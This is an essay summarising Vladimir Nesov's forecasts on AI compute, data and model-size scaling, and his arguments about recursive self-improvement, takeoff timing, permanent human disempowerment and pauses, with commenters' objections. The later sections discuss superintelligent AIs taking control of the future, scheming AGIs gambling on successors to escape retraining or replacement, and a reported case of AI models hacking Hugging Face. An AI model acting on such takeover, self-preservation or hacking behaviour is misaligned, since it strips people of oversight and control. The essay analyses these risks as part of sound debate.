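| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 A100 | 7.2e18 | 2e25 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1e20 | 3e26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 (Abilene) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1e21 | 4e27 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | not given | 1.5e22 | 5e28 | $140 billion |

Speed increases about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Most of this comes from spending, which grows by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which nobody could afford unless AI had already transformed the economy.

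When budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 systems gave Nesov 1.42 times a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates 1.39 after inflation. At 1.4 times a year, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22 to 23 years,

or until about 2050. Nesov describes the later pace as 3.7 times slower. This compares logarithms (ln 3.55 is about 1.27 and ln 1.4 about 0.34), so it means that any given multiple takes 3.7 times as long to reach. The yearly growth factors themselves differ by only about 2.5 times.

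One commenter made the same forecast from the supply side. If chip production grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and each chip's efficiency by 1.2, compute grows by 1.56 a year, and the slowdown is 2.8-fold. The commenter suspected that Nesov had assumed chipmakers' profit margins would stay fixed, when a stagnant market would reduce them. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% or so of a system's cost, so removing them would be a one-time gain of 2.8 years out of 22.5. If margins fell early, the fall would add to growth before 2029 and sharpen the contrast with the slower growth afterward.

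But Nesov conceded a point about spending. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and the biggest technology companies now spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth after an AI bust would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045, with growth of roughly 1.55 times a year. The two agreed on that figure, though Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery, not steady growth. Another commenter thought the chip improvements might depend on rising sales, in which case the slowdown would be worse.

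The whole forecast assumes that AI brings no transformative commercial success and that training on automatically checkable tasks (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) does not work at scale. Nesov did not particularly expect this, but could not rule it out. By late 2026 Nesov had moved the date of the big slowdown to 2032 or later, and guessed that a leading AI company could have 40 gigawatts of its own compute by the end of 2030.

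### The data wall

The same post argued that text would run out at about the same time as money. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. If a run with C FLOPs works best at r tokens per parameter, the number of tokens it wants is

D = √(r × C / 6).

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, DeepMind's Chinchilla study put r at about 20, and Meta's Llama 3 report later found 40 with a much larger compute budget. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, on each token. Nesov's source on these models is apparently *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). In its experiments with 1e21 FLOPs, the best number of active parameters fell from 2.9 billion in a dense model to 1.3 billion in a model that used one parameter in 20. With about 2.2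 times fewer active parameters, the same compute covers about 2.2 times as many tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises about fivefold. Nesov took the increase to be threefold for models that use one parameter in 8 and sixfold for one in 32, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same direction of change at every compute budget it tested.

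At 240 tokens per parameter, a training run of 4e27 FLOPs needs 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5e28 FLOPs needs 1,400 trillion. The available data falls short of these amounts, a gap called the data wall. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, most of them low quality. The reported training sets for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

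The figure of 240 is extrapolated from experiments about four million times smaller than the 2026 run. A commenter pointed to newer work in which the best ratio keeps rising with compute, which would make the shortage worse. Nesov expected the ratio to stay roughly stable. The ratios used in practice are a poor guide to the best one, because developers often train small models for longer than is optimal to make them cheap to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), which checked 257 models, found a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter among MoE models. At that ratio, a model with a trillion active parameters would need 1,640 trillion tokens.

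The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found almost no harm up to about four passes, useful gains up to about 16, and none after 40. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth nearly as much as new text. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones after four or five passes when training is short, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. That is encouraging for runs near Nesov's ratio of 240, but the models in that comparison had at most 361 million parameters.

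In 2025 Nesov thought that repetition could close much of the gap for the 2026 run, since 40 trillion tokens read five times make 200 trillion. For the 2028 run it would probably not work well, and the compute would go to other uses, such as training on video. In 2026 Nesov adopted a rule for splitting the shortfall between repetition and a larger model, based on a May paper, apparently Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. If you have 25 times too little data, you make the model five times larger than you otherwise would and read the data five times. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the usual formula for a model's error. In its simplest form the penalty is

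P × R × N / U,

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the amount of unique text and P a constant. In one test they had 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOPs. A law that treats repeated text as new recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text better.

Those numbers fit Nesov's rule almost exactly, since the square root of ten is a little over three. In the other two settings they tested, the best recipe used a smaller model and more passes than the rule would give. Chai and Xiong disagree with the rule more sharply. In their fits, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes when text is scarce, so repetition should make up nearly all of the shortfall until further passes stop helping. Nesov acknowledged that measurements at 1e19 FLOPs are not very convincing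 evidence about runs at 5e29. The rule alone roughly doubles his projected model size for 2028.

Nesov also treats the wall as uncertain. Public research on training mostly assumed unlimited data, and a few years of deliberate work on using less might keep the labs from hitting the wall before 2030.

### Memory and model size

A model must also fit in memory when people use it. To generate each token, the chips read the model's weights (its parameters) from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. A large model has to be spread over many chips, and it runs quickly and cheaply only if very fast links connect them. Nesov calls a group of chips connected this way a "scale-up world", though "scale-up system" is the more common term.

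Nvidia's GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of HBM. Roughly half is needed for the working memory of conversations in progress. The other 10 terabytes, at one byte per parameter, can hold a model of 10 trillion parameters. The earlier eight-chip H100 servers had 0.64 terabytes, enough for about 320 billion parameters by the same calculation. On this account, AI companies could train much bigger models in 2024 and 2025 than they could afford to offer to all their users.

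A reader objected that one system's memory can't be a hard limit, because DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, served its V3 model across 40 servers and 320 chips at once. Nesov replied that V3's design makes this possible, but that developers probably can't keep to the same design constraints in the largest models. This is a guess about engineering, and Nesov calls the limit a soft one.

Nesov later allowed for a few systems working in sequence. Each system adds the time it takes to read its memory, so faster memory allows a longer sequence. Reading all the HBM takes 36 milliseconds on a GB300 and 13 milliseconds on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Nesov calculates that a sequence generating about 80 tokens a second can contain one GB300 rack or four Rubin racks.

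The 2026 post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* combines the limits on power, data and memory. It assumes that there are 200 trillion unique tokens, and that models use one in 8 of their parameters until 2027 and one in 30 afterwards.

| Model year | Power for pretraining | FLOPs | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | under 1 |
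| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

Total parameters rise eightfold in 2028, mostly because larger memory allows a switch to sparser models. Active parameters only double. From 2028 on, the main constraint is pretraining compute, and memory is more than sufficient.

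In the fall of 2026 Nesov gave rounder figures of 2 trillion total parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

### Had pretraining stalled?

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Some concluded that scaling up pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains.

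Nesov thought this was mistaken. Returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, and the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each taken about a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold increase should bring about half as much improvement. GPT-4.5 also came out before the racks that could have served it cheaply or given it much RLVR were available, so people were comparing it with smaller models that had received more RLVR. Nesov considered Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, the first models to combine 2024-scale pretraining with a full course of RLVR. He thought models with 100 to 400 times their compute would probably follow in 2029 to 2031.

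A commenter put this case to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that the growth of pretraining had stalled. Ord replied that they disagreed less than it seemed. He said the scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, might well still hold. But he thought the yearly growth in compute for leading models had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brought less benefit, possibly because the labs had already used all the books and were left with things like Reddit comments. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's leading model had only about twice the training compute of GPT-4, almost three years later. xAI had scaled up the most and had about the fifth-best model. Ord saw companies' inability to afford to serve larger models as part of the explanation for the stall, not an argument against it.

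Ord is right about those three years, and Nesov's account of the memory shortage supports him. Ord said that the slump might be temporary or permanent, whereas Nesov predicted larger models as soon as new racks arrived and eased the shortage. In the fall of 2026 Nesov judged that the past year had probably brought the fastest growth in model size there would ever be, and he put Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Astra at perhaps 10 trillion to 20 trillion parameters. If those guesses are right, the slump was temporary. It is harder to tell whether each tenfold increase improves models as much as it used to, because the labs expanded RLVR over the same period.

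### How the forecasts have done

OpenAI's naming implied that GPT-5 would use a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Early in 2025, Nesov calculated that a model with that much compute could not appear before late 2025, so a GPT-5 released sooner would have to use less. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Nesov now thinks it was GPT-4o with RLVR added. Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used about twice GPT-4's compute also fits his forecast.

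**Abilene.** In 2026 Nesov still put the site at 400,000 chips, the corrected count, which is at the low end of the original range. In July 2025 Crusoe's chief executive said that the last six buildings would start coming online in just over 200 days, which Nesov took to mean between February and June 2026. By November 2025 Nesov expected this around summer 2026. Part of the site was in use by March 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was training a model there.

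**OpenAI's lag.** In late 2025 Nesov predicted that OpenAI would briefly catch up in model size during 2026, then fall behind again until late 2028 or 2029, because it depended on Nvidia while Google and Anthropic had access to Google's TPU chips, whose scale-up systems held 50 terabytes or more. He allowed for OpenAI finding another supplier. The predicted catch-up seems to have happened with Astra. The second lag is not due until 2027, but Nesov's later posts make it look less likely, since OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeno, apparently for models of 40 to 60 trillion parameters. Google had the hardware for a giant model in 2026, but by Nesov's estimate its Gemini Argon is no larger than Anthropic's Opus.

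In March 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had just finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. When GPT-5.5 came out a month later, Nesov thought it was too soon for it to be Spud and expected something larger to follow, but GPT-5.5 was Spud. Nesov then inferred that OpenAI probably had no model in the class of Anthropic's much larger Mythos, later considered that GPT-5.5 might be in that class after all, and returned to a smaller estimate of GPT-5.5's size once Astra appeared.

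The forecast for 2028 depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra system, and Nesov's account of it changed repeatedly. In 2025 the plan was a single large rack called Kyber with 147 terabytes of HBM. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a system of eight smaller racks linked together. Nesov guessed that it would use ordinary Rubin chips and reach Kyber's scale a year early. The research firm SemiAnalysis then reported that it would use Rubin Ultra chips and cost too much to ship in volume, and Nesov stopped counting on it. In June, rumors of shorter memory stacks lowered the expected figure for Kyber to 110 terabytes, and in July there were rumors that Kyber was late. Nvidia then confirmed the eight-rack system for Rubin Ultra, and Nesov expects that system to hold about 110 terabytes. He kept his projection of 200 trillion parameters, but it now depends on a system that he had not expected Nvidia to sell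 in significant quantities.

Almost none of Nesov's parameter counts can be checked, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them for their leading models. He infers them from prices, speeds and the hardware available. Prices are weak evidence because nobody outside the companies knows their profit margins. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos at first, against $5 for Opus 4.7, which suggests that Mythos is bigger but not by how much. In 2025 Nesov put GPT-5 at 1 trillion to 2 trillion parameters, and in 2026 at perhaps 600 billion, though OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its size in between.

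Estimates are firmer for models with public weights. OpenAI reported that its gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and has 5.1 billion active parameters. From these figures, Nesov estimated that it was trained on 94 trillion to 188 trillion tokens, depending on the number format. That is several times the largest training sets Nesov had cited a few months earlier, though some of the tokens may be repeated data.

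## Self-improving AI, human disempowerment and a pause

Nesov uses the compute forecasts to judge when AI might start building its own successors and what would happen to people afterward. Both judgments depend on how much RLVR can teach a model, and Nesov's view of that has changed since 2024.

### What RLVR can teach

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed that RLVR could teach a language model to reason at length. Nesov concluded that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, would probably come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can keep developing technology without human help. He argued that evolution produced human minds without understanding them, and that a merely competent AI engineer could likewise improve AI designs by trial and error. It would not need the originality of a mathematician like Alexander Grothendieck. Nesov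 was unsure whether scaling alone would ever produce such originality.

In 2025 an experiment made Nesov doubt how much RLVR added. The researchers gave a model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. RLVR raised the models' scores when k was small and lowered them when k was large. Nesov put the crossover at 50 to 400 attempts, and more training moved it to a smaller k.

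Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. RLVR then makes it solve 60% of the problems every time, but it stops trying the approaches that would have solved the rest. On a single attempt, the score rises from 1% to 60%. With more attempts, the trained model stays at 60%, while the base model's expected share of problems solved is 1 − 0.99^k after k attempts, which passes 60% at the 92nd attempt and reaches 98% by the 400th. On this reading, RLVR makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and may teach it nothing new.

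Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that in competition programming OpenAI's o3 did better with 50 submissions than o1 did with 10,000. In a comment collected in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, Nesov replied that o3 probably had a different base model. If the crossover lay near 200 attempts, o1's 10,000 submissions might be equivalent to about 400 from its base model, and o3's 50 to about 100 from a better one. This defence weakened in 2026, when Nesov accepted strong evidence that o3 and GPT-4o, apparently o1's base model, came from the same original pretraining run. More of o3's advantage therefore probably came from RLVR.

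By about the start of 2026 Nesov thought more highly of RLVR. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which is small by current standards, had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he took this as proof that RLVR could produce superhuman ability in the skills it targets. He now believed that pretraining gives a model shallow but general intelligence, while RLVR gives it deep, creative intelligence in one skill at a time. The resulting abilities are uneven because someone at the AI company has to pick each skill and build its tasks by hand.

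Later in 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had found new results on a set of mathematical problems. The tokens needed would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. Astra wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The results remove most of the earlier doubt about whether AI can do novel conceptual thought, at least in mathematics. But they also fit Nesov's later view, because a computer can mark work in mathematics. Nesov points out that philosophy offers nothing comparable to practice on, and that even people suffer from this.

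### Prosaic RSI

If every skill needs its own tasks, the obvious remedy is to have AI write them. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens. A model might make 16 attempts at each task and use 20,000 tokens per attempt, or about 300,000 tokens per task. That would be enough for a billion tasks, more than any company could write by hand.

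Prosaic RSI begins when AI can do this work and the rest of the routine, using known methods to find gaps in a model's abilities, write tasks and graders to fill them, and train the next model. Nesov had expected 2027 models to be barely capable of learning the necessary skills, and 2028 models to be the first with a comfortable margin of ability. Astra led him to move this forecast about a year earlier, and he now considers the first prototypes plausible in 2027.

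Nesov thinks prosaic recursive self-improvement (RSI) lacks a necessary ingredient for a quick takeoff, a runaway rise to superintelligence (AI far more capable than all of humanity). The usual argument for a quick takeoff is that chips are faster than brains, so AI should soon surpass people once it can do research at all. Nesov sums up the problem as "Fast reasoning, slow learning." A model may think 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person, but it acquires deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. This slows research because most inventions build on earlier ones. A very smart model might discover something well beyond what it already understands, but mastering that discovery and building on it has to wait for the next model.

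This is also why Nesov puts less weight than others do on the date when AI takes over AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would both automate routine research and have substantial new ideas. Nesov replied that even AI that did both might not start a takeoff, since human researchers have substantial ideas too and have not started one.

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), Nesov estimates how long this state could last if nobody finds a better way for AI to learn. In his scenario, prosaic RSI arrives between 2028 and 2032, and within two or three years the resulting AGIs make robots useful for almost everything. Industry then takes three to five years to convert to making robots, as it did to making AI chips after ChatGPT. By 2034 to 2039, robots are building robots on a scale that matches human industry. If their output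 doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. By 2044 to 2050, there is enough compute to shorten the model-building cycle a thousandfold, and centuries of research fit into months.

The 2050 date is an upper bound. Nesov gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, and says it will come by 2060 unless a ban or some other disruption prevents it. The thousandfold speedup is probably too high, because the steps of a training run have to happen in order, which limits how much extra chips can shorten it.

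A reader found the scenario surprising, saying that models have improved so fast that superintelligence seems likely by 2030. Nesov answered that the models able to run prosaic RSI will be huge and will arrive just as compute growth slows. The largest model he projects for 2031 takes 10 gigawatts to pretrain. A thousandfold speedup would take 10 terawatts, and no company could buy that much compute at any price, because the world has too few of the machines that print advanced chips.

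In the longer discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, another reader asked whether models might soon need much less compute. The AI company Magic had announced a model that matched leading open base models with half the training compute of GPT-3, about $500,000 worth today. Nesov replied that better research skill does not help if a model can learn its own discoveries only as fast as new models are built. This does not fully answer the question, because if a sufficiently capable model took a hundredth of the compute to train, the model-building cycle could be much shorter, even without robots.

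Nesov also defended the idea that AI research might go 15 years without a breakthrough by saying that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took more than 60 years to invent. A commenter answered that transformers were useless until computers were fast enough to run them. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison, because Nesov thinks existing compute would be enough for the next breakthrough.

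### Continual learning

The main breakthrough Nesov has in mind is continual learning. He distinguishes a weak form, which may arrive soon, from a strong form that could end the slow period at any time.

The weak form is a longer working memory. In 2025 Nesov took seriously a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that this might be enough. At 30,000 tokens a day, a memory of 15 million tokens covers 500 days of work. Nesov later became more doubtful, because a model learns far less from reading something into memory than from training. A model can't become a top chess player by reading about chess, however much it can remember. This form could still make a lot of money and put many people out of work, which might alert the public and politicians to AGI before it became much more dangerous.

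Strong continual learning would update a model's weights as it works, teaching it skills as deep as those from RLVR without damaging the ones it has. A model could then learn each of its discoveries immediately. Nesov expects this to lead quickly to AI that redesigns its own architecture, and then to superintelligence. Since the method would be an algorithm rather than a bigger machine, anyone with a capable open-weight model might be able to use it. Safeguards on closed models would then matter much less, as would removing skills from open models before release.

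Even the weak form carries a risk. Developers can now read much of a model's reasoning as text, but a model with an unlimited memory would probably store what it had learned as numbers that nobody can interpret, and its later reasoning would depend on them. Nesov therefore wants policymakers to treat an intention to develop continual learning much like an intention to build superintelligence.

### Permanent disempowerment

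Nesov finds the phrase "loss of control" ambiguous because it can refer to control of an AI, of the world or of the future. An AI that has escaped its developers might still be too weak to threaten the world, and people who had lost control of the world might hope to regain it, but losing control of the future is permanent. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that the present course of AI development probably leads to this permanent loss, though people may live comfortably after it.

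Language models learn from human writing, and companies try, with some success, to give them decent values. Nesov's argument starts by supposing that this could give superintelligent AIs slight goodwill toward humanity, roughly as much as people would have toward a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources. The argument also requires the AIs to pass this attitude on to their successors.

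A superintelligence could let people live very well on a tiny share of its matter and energy. Those are the only resources it would really have to give up, since it would have the best possible technology anyway. It would also have no reason to mistreat people. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for humans.

But AIs with so little concern for humanity would have no reason to give it more than that tiny share. Humanity would lose nearly all of the about 4 billion galaxies within reach. Good technology can't make up for this loss, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. People could never grow into minds equal to the strongest AIs, and their resources would run out sooner in the distant future. Nesov thinks this could matter to people alive today, since a superintelligence that let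 them survive could almost certainly let them live indefinitely too.

When a reader asked how likely these outcomes were, Nesov gave about a 2% chance that humanity would keep a significant part of the universe, 20% for extinction, and perhaps 1% for a future badly at odds with what people would have wanted. That leaves roughly three-quarters for permanent disempowerment. "Humanity" here includes whatever descends from it. Nesov accepts that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone now living die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which most people would not call survival.

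One commenter thought this outcome required a very narrow range of goodwill. With a little less, the AIs would let humanity die out, and with a little more, they would share power. Nesov agrees that the argument fails without some minimal goodwill. But the range is wider than the commenter suggests, because keeping humanity alive would take so little of the AIs' resources. If it took a billionth, AIs willing to give a billionth and AIs willing to give a thousandth would both keep humanity alive and powerless, so the greater danger is that the AIs do not care at all.

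Another reader repeated Yudkowsky's analogy between a superintelligence and a billionaire. Leaving Earth its sliver of sunlight would take about as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a few dollars would of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't hand strangers a few dollars. Nesov replied that even a billionaire can't afford to help everyone with a similar claim, whereas there is only one humanity, and its cause would be unusually noticeable. The reader wondered whether humanity might look no more important to a superintelligence than one stranger does to a billionaire. Nesov conceded that the small size of the sacrifice "only helps up to a point" and returned to his reasons for expecting goodwill, such as training on human language.

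The same reader pointed to indigenous peoples and to species that humans wiped out, and asked why AIs that learn their values from people would behave better. Another commenter answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough. Nesov's contrast with factory farming does not cover these cases well, because settlers often drove people out to get their land, not to make use of them. AIs might want Earth's matter too. They would have a reason to build quickly, starting here, because the universe's expansion carries galaxies out of reach. Nesov grants that the AIs would have to decide to save humanity before too little was left, and suggests that the way to do it with the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone and rebuild them later.

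### Would AIs want a pause?

Nesov thinks the first AGIs might delay superintelligence, although the discussion so far assumes that it follows soon after AGI. An AGI only somewhat smarter than people would face the same alignment problem they do, because it could not be sure that a superintelligence would share its values. If the problem is hard, influential groups of AGIs might enforce a long pause on building anything smarter, perhaps for decades. Nesov has suggested having early AGIs work on policy tools for such a pause, even if they produce only half-finished ideas.

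People might not gain much from such a pause. AGIs can think faster than people, copy themselves and pool what they learn, and Nesov expects society to keep handing them control voluntarily. The pause could also lead to open conflict, because the AGIs could no longer count on superintelligence to win it for them.

A commenter agreed that scheming AGIs would probably want a pause if they were in control, but thought that otherwise they might gamble on more powerful AIs, expecting these to match their preferences better than the humans in charge do and to have a better chance of taking over. This objection is serious for the early period, when an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it has little to lose by gambling. It is weaker in the later situation Nesov describes, where AGIs already have enough influence to stop everyone else. Another commenter doubted that AIs would feel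 attached to their current values and expected any real AGI to want faster progress.

In 2026 Nesov argued that the character companies give their models matters more when learning is slow, because AIs of roughly human ability could then be around for years before anything replaced them. He also thought these AIs might handle the start of strong self-improvement better than people would. Competent AGIs that started it themselves might preserve whatever alignment they had, whereas human researchers who stumbled on a breakthrough would not know what they were doing.

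### Slowing AI down

Nesov would prefer to wait much longer than most supporters of a pause suggest. In a 2025 comment, he described waiting "a few centuries" before superintelligence as the appropriate caution, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions 1,000 years. He estimates that one more galaxy moves out of reach every few years, so a 1,000-year delay would lose a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion, or about one ten-millionth. By his estimates, humanity will probably lose nearly everything if it rushes.

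The usual objection is that other disasters might destroy humanity during a pause. Nesov answers that over 1,000 years nearly all such risks come from humans, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause could probably deal with those too. The second point doesn't quite follow, because governments can watch the few factories that make advanced chips, while a small group might be able to make a dangerous virus almost anywhere.

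A long pause would also deprive people now alive of their chance at a much longer life. Nesov suggests cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people sincerely object to a pause for this reason. A commenter gave sincere reasons for refusing cryonics, doubting that a rebuilt mind would be the same person and fearing power cuts. Nesov explained that the storage vessels need no electricity. They lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so staff only have to top them up every few days. The commenter said that refusing might have been a mistake, but kept the doubt about identity. Nesov's inference about people's sincerity therefore looks weak.

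Nesov expects little from "pacing the frontier", the slowdown people discussed most in 2026. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed an open letter asking the world to prepare for pacing, and the alarm after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In Nesov's reading, companies would spend more time making each new model safe before using it, but they could keep building data centers and training larger models in the meantime. If every model came out four months late, progress would run four months behind but at the same speed as before, even if the policy lasted for years.

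A commenter agreed, but noted that the extra time might double the safety work on each model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* observes that many pacing methods reduce the compute companies use to develop frontier models, and discusses moving the freed compute to safety research or to serving existing models. Such a policy could slow progress itself, so Nesov's criticism applies only to pacing that leaves that compute unchanged.

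Company safety rules may not slow scaling much either. Anthropic's Fable model passes a request to a weaker model at the slightest sign of danger. Nesov expects this method to let companies sell far more powerful and badly misaligned models, while using the unrestricted versions internally.

If takeoff first needs a large number of robots, governments can delay it by restricting the compute that runs AI and the industrial growth that follows. But a breakthrough in continual learning might need no more compute than existed in 2026. To prevent such a breakthrough, Nesov says, the world would have to cut total compute below its 2026 level or develop a taboo against the research. He adds that more compute makes the breakthrough more likely by allowing more experiments. By that reasoning, a cap on compute would still delay it, though nobody could say by how much.

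### Unfinished theory for AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Nesov argues that even if no pause comes, research that needs decades, such as the decision theory he used to work on, is still worth doing because AI may be able to finish it. People can direct an AI researcher toward a line of work only as well as they understand that work themselves. If they have a half-built theory, they can write a precise request and judge whether the AI is on the right track, rather than relying on the AI's own judgment about what to study. The argument holds even if takeoff is near, and it is strongest for work with no short-term use.

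Charbel-Raphaël, who also works on AI safety, disagreed, and guessed that short timelines make deep theoretical research about ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from testing current models and from governance. It might also go in the wrong direction and could then mislead the AIs that inherit it. Researchers who enjoy theory also have a motive to believe an argument in its favor.

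The last point could apply to Nesov, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The opportunity cost does, because Nesov shows that unfinished theory keeps some value, not that it is worth more than the alternatives. The factor of ten is only a guess, and even if it is right, theory could be worth some people's time if very few others are working on it.

David Manheim, another researcher, strongly agreed with Nesov, but for different reasons. Manheim thought superintelligence might still be far off even if early AGI came soon, and that aligning AGI would not necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. He also thought too many people were planning only for the outcome they considered most likely. Manheim's argument supports work on theory because there may be time to use it, whereas Nesov had tried to make a case for theory that holds even if there isn't. Nesov's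 later scenario of slow-learning AGIs combines the two arguments, since AIs could then have years to work on the theory before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Other readers asked whether AI would take up these projects. One thought that the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers worked on, so theorists should first win the companies' respect. Another replied that outsiders could prompt the same models themselves, as they do now. That depends on companies continuing to sell their best models and enough computing time to run them, but a third reader expected companies to keep most of their compute for their own research once AI could do that research. Another objection was that the AI doing the work would be untrustworthy. Nesov's argument only partly addresses this, because a better theory makes an AI's mistakes easier to notice but does not make the AI honest.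 One commenter concluded that if AI help is close, the most useful thing to prepare is a way of checking whether an approach works.
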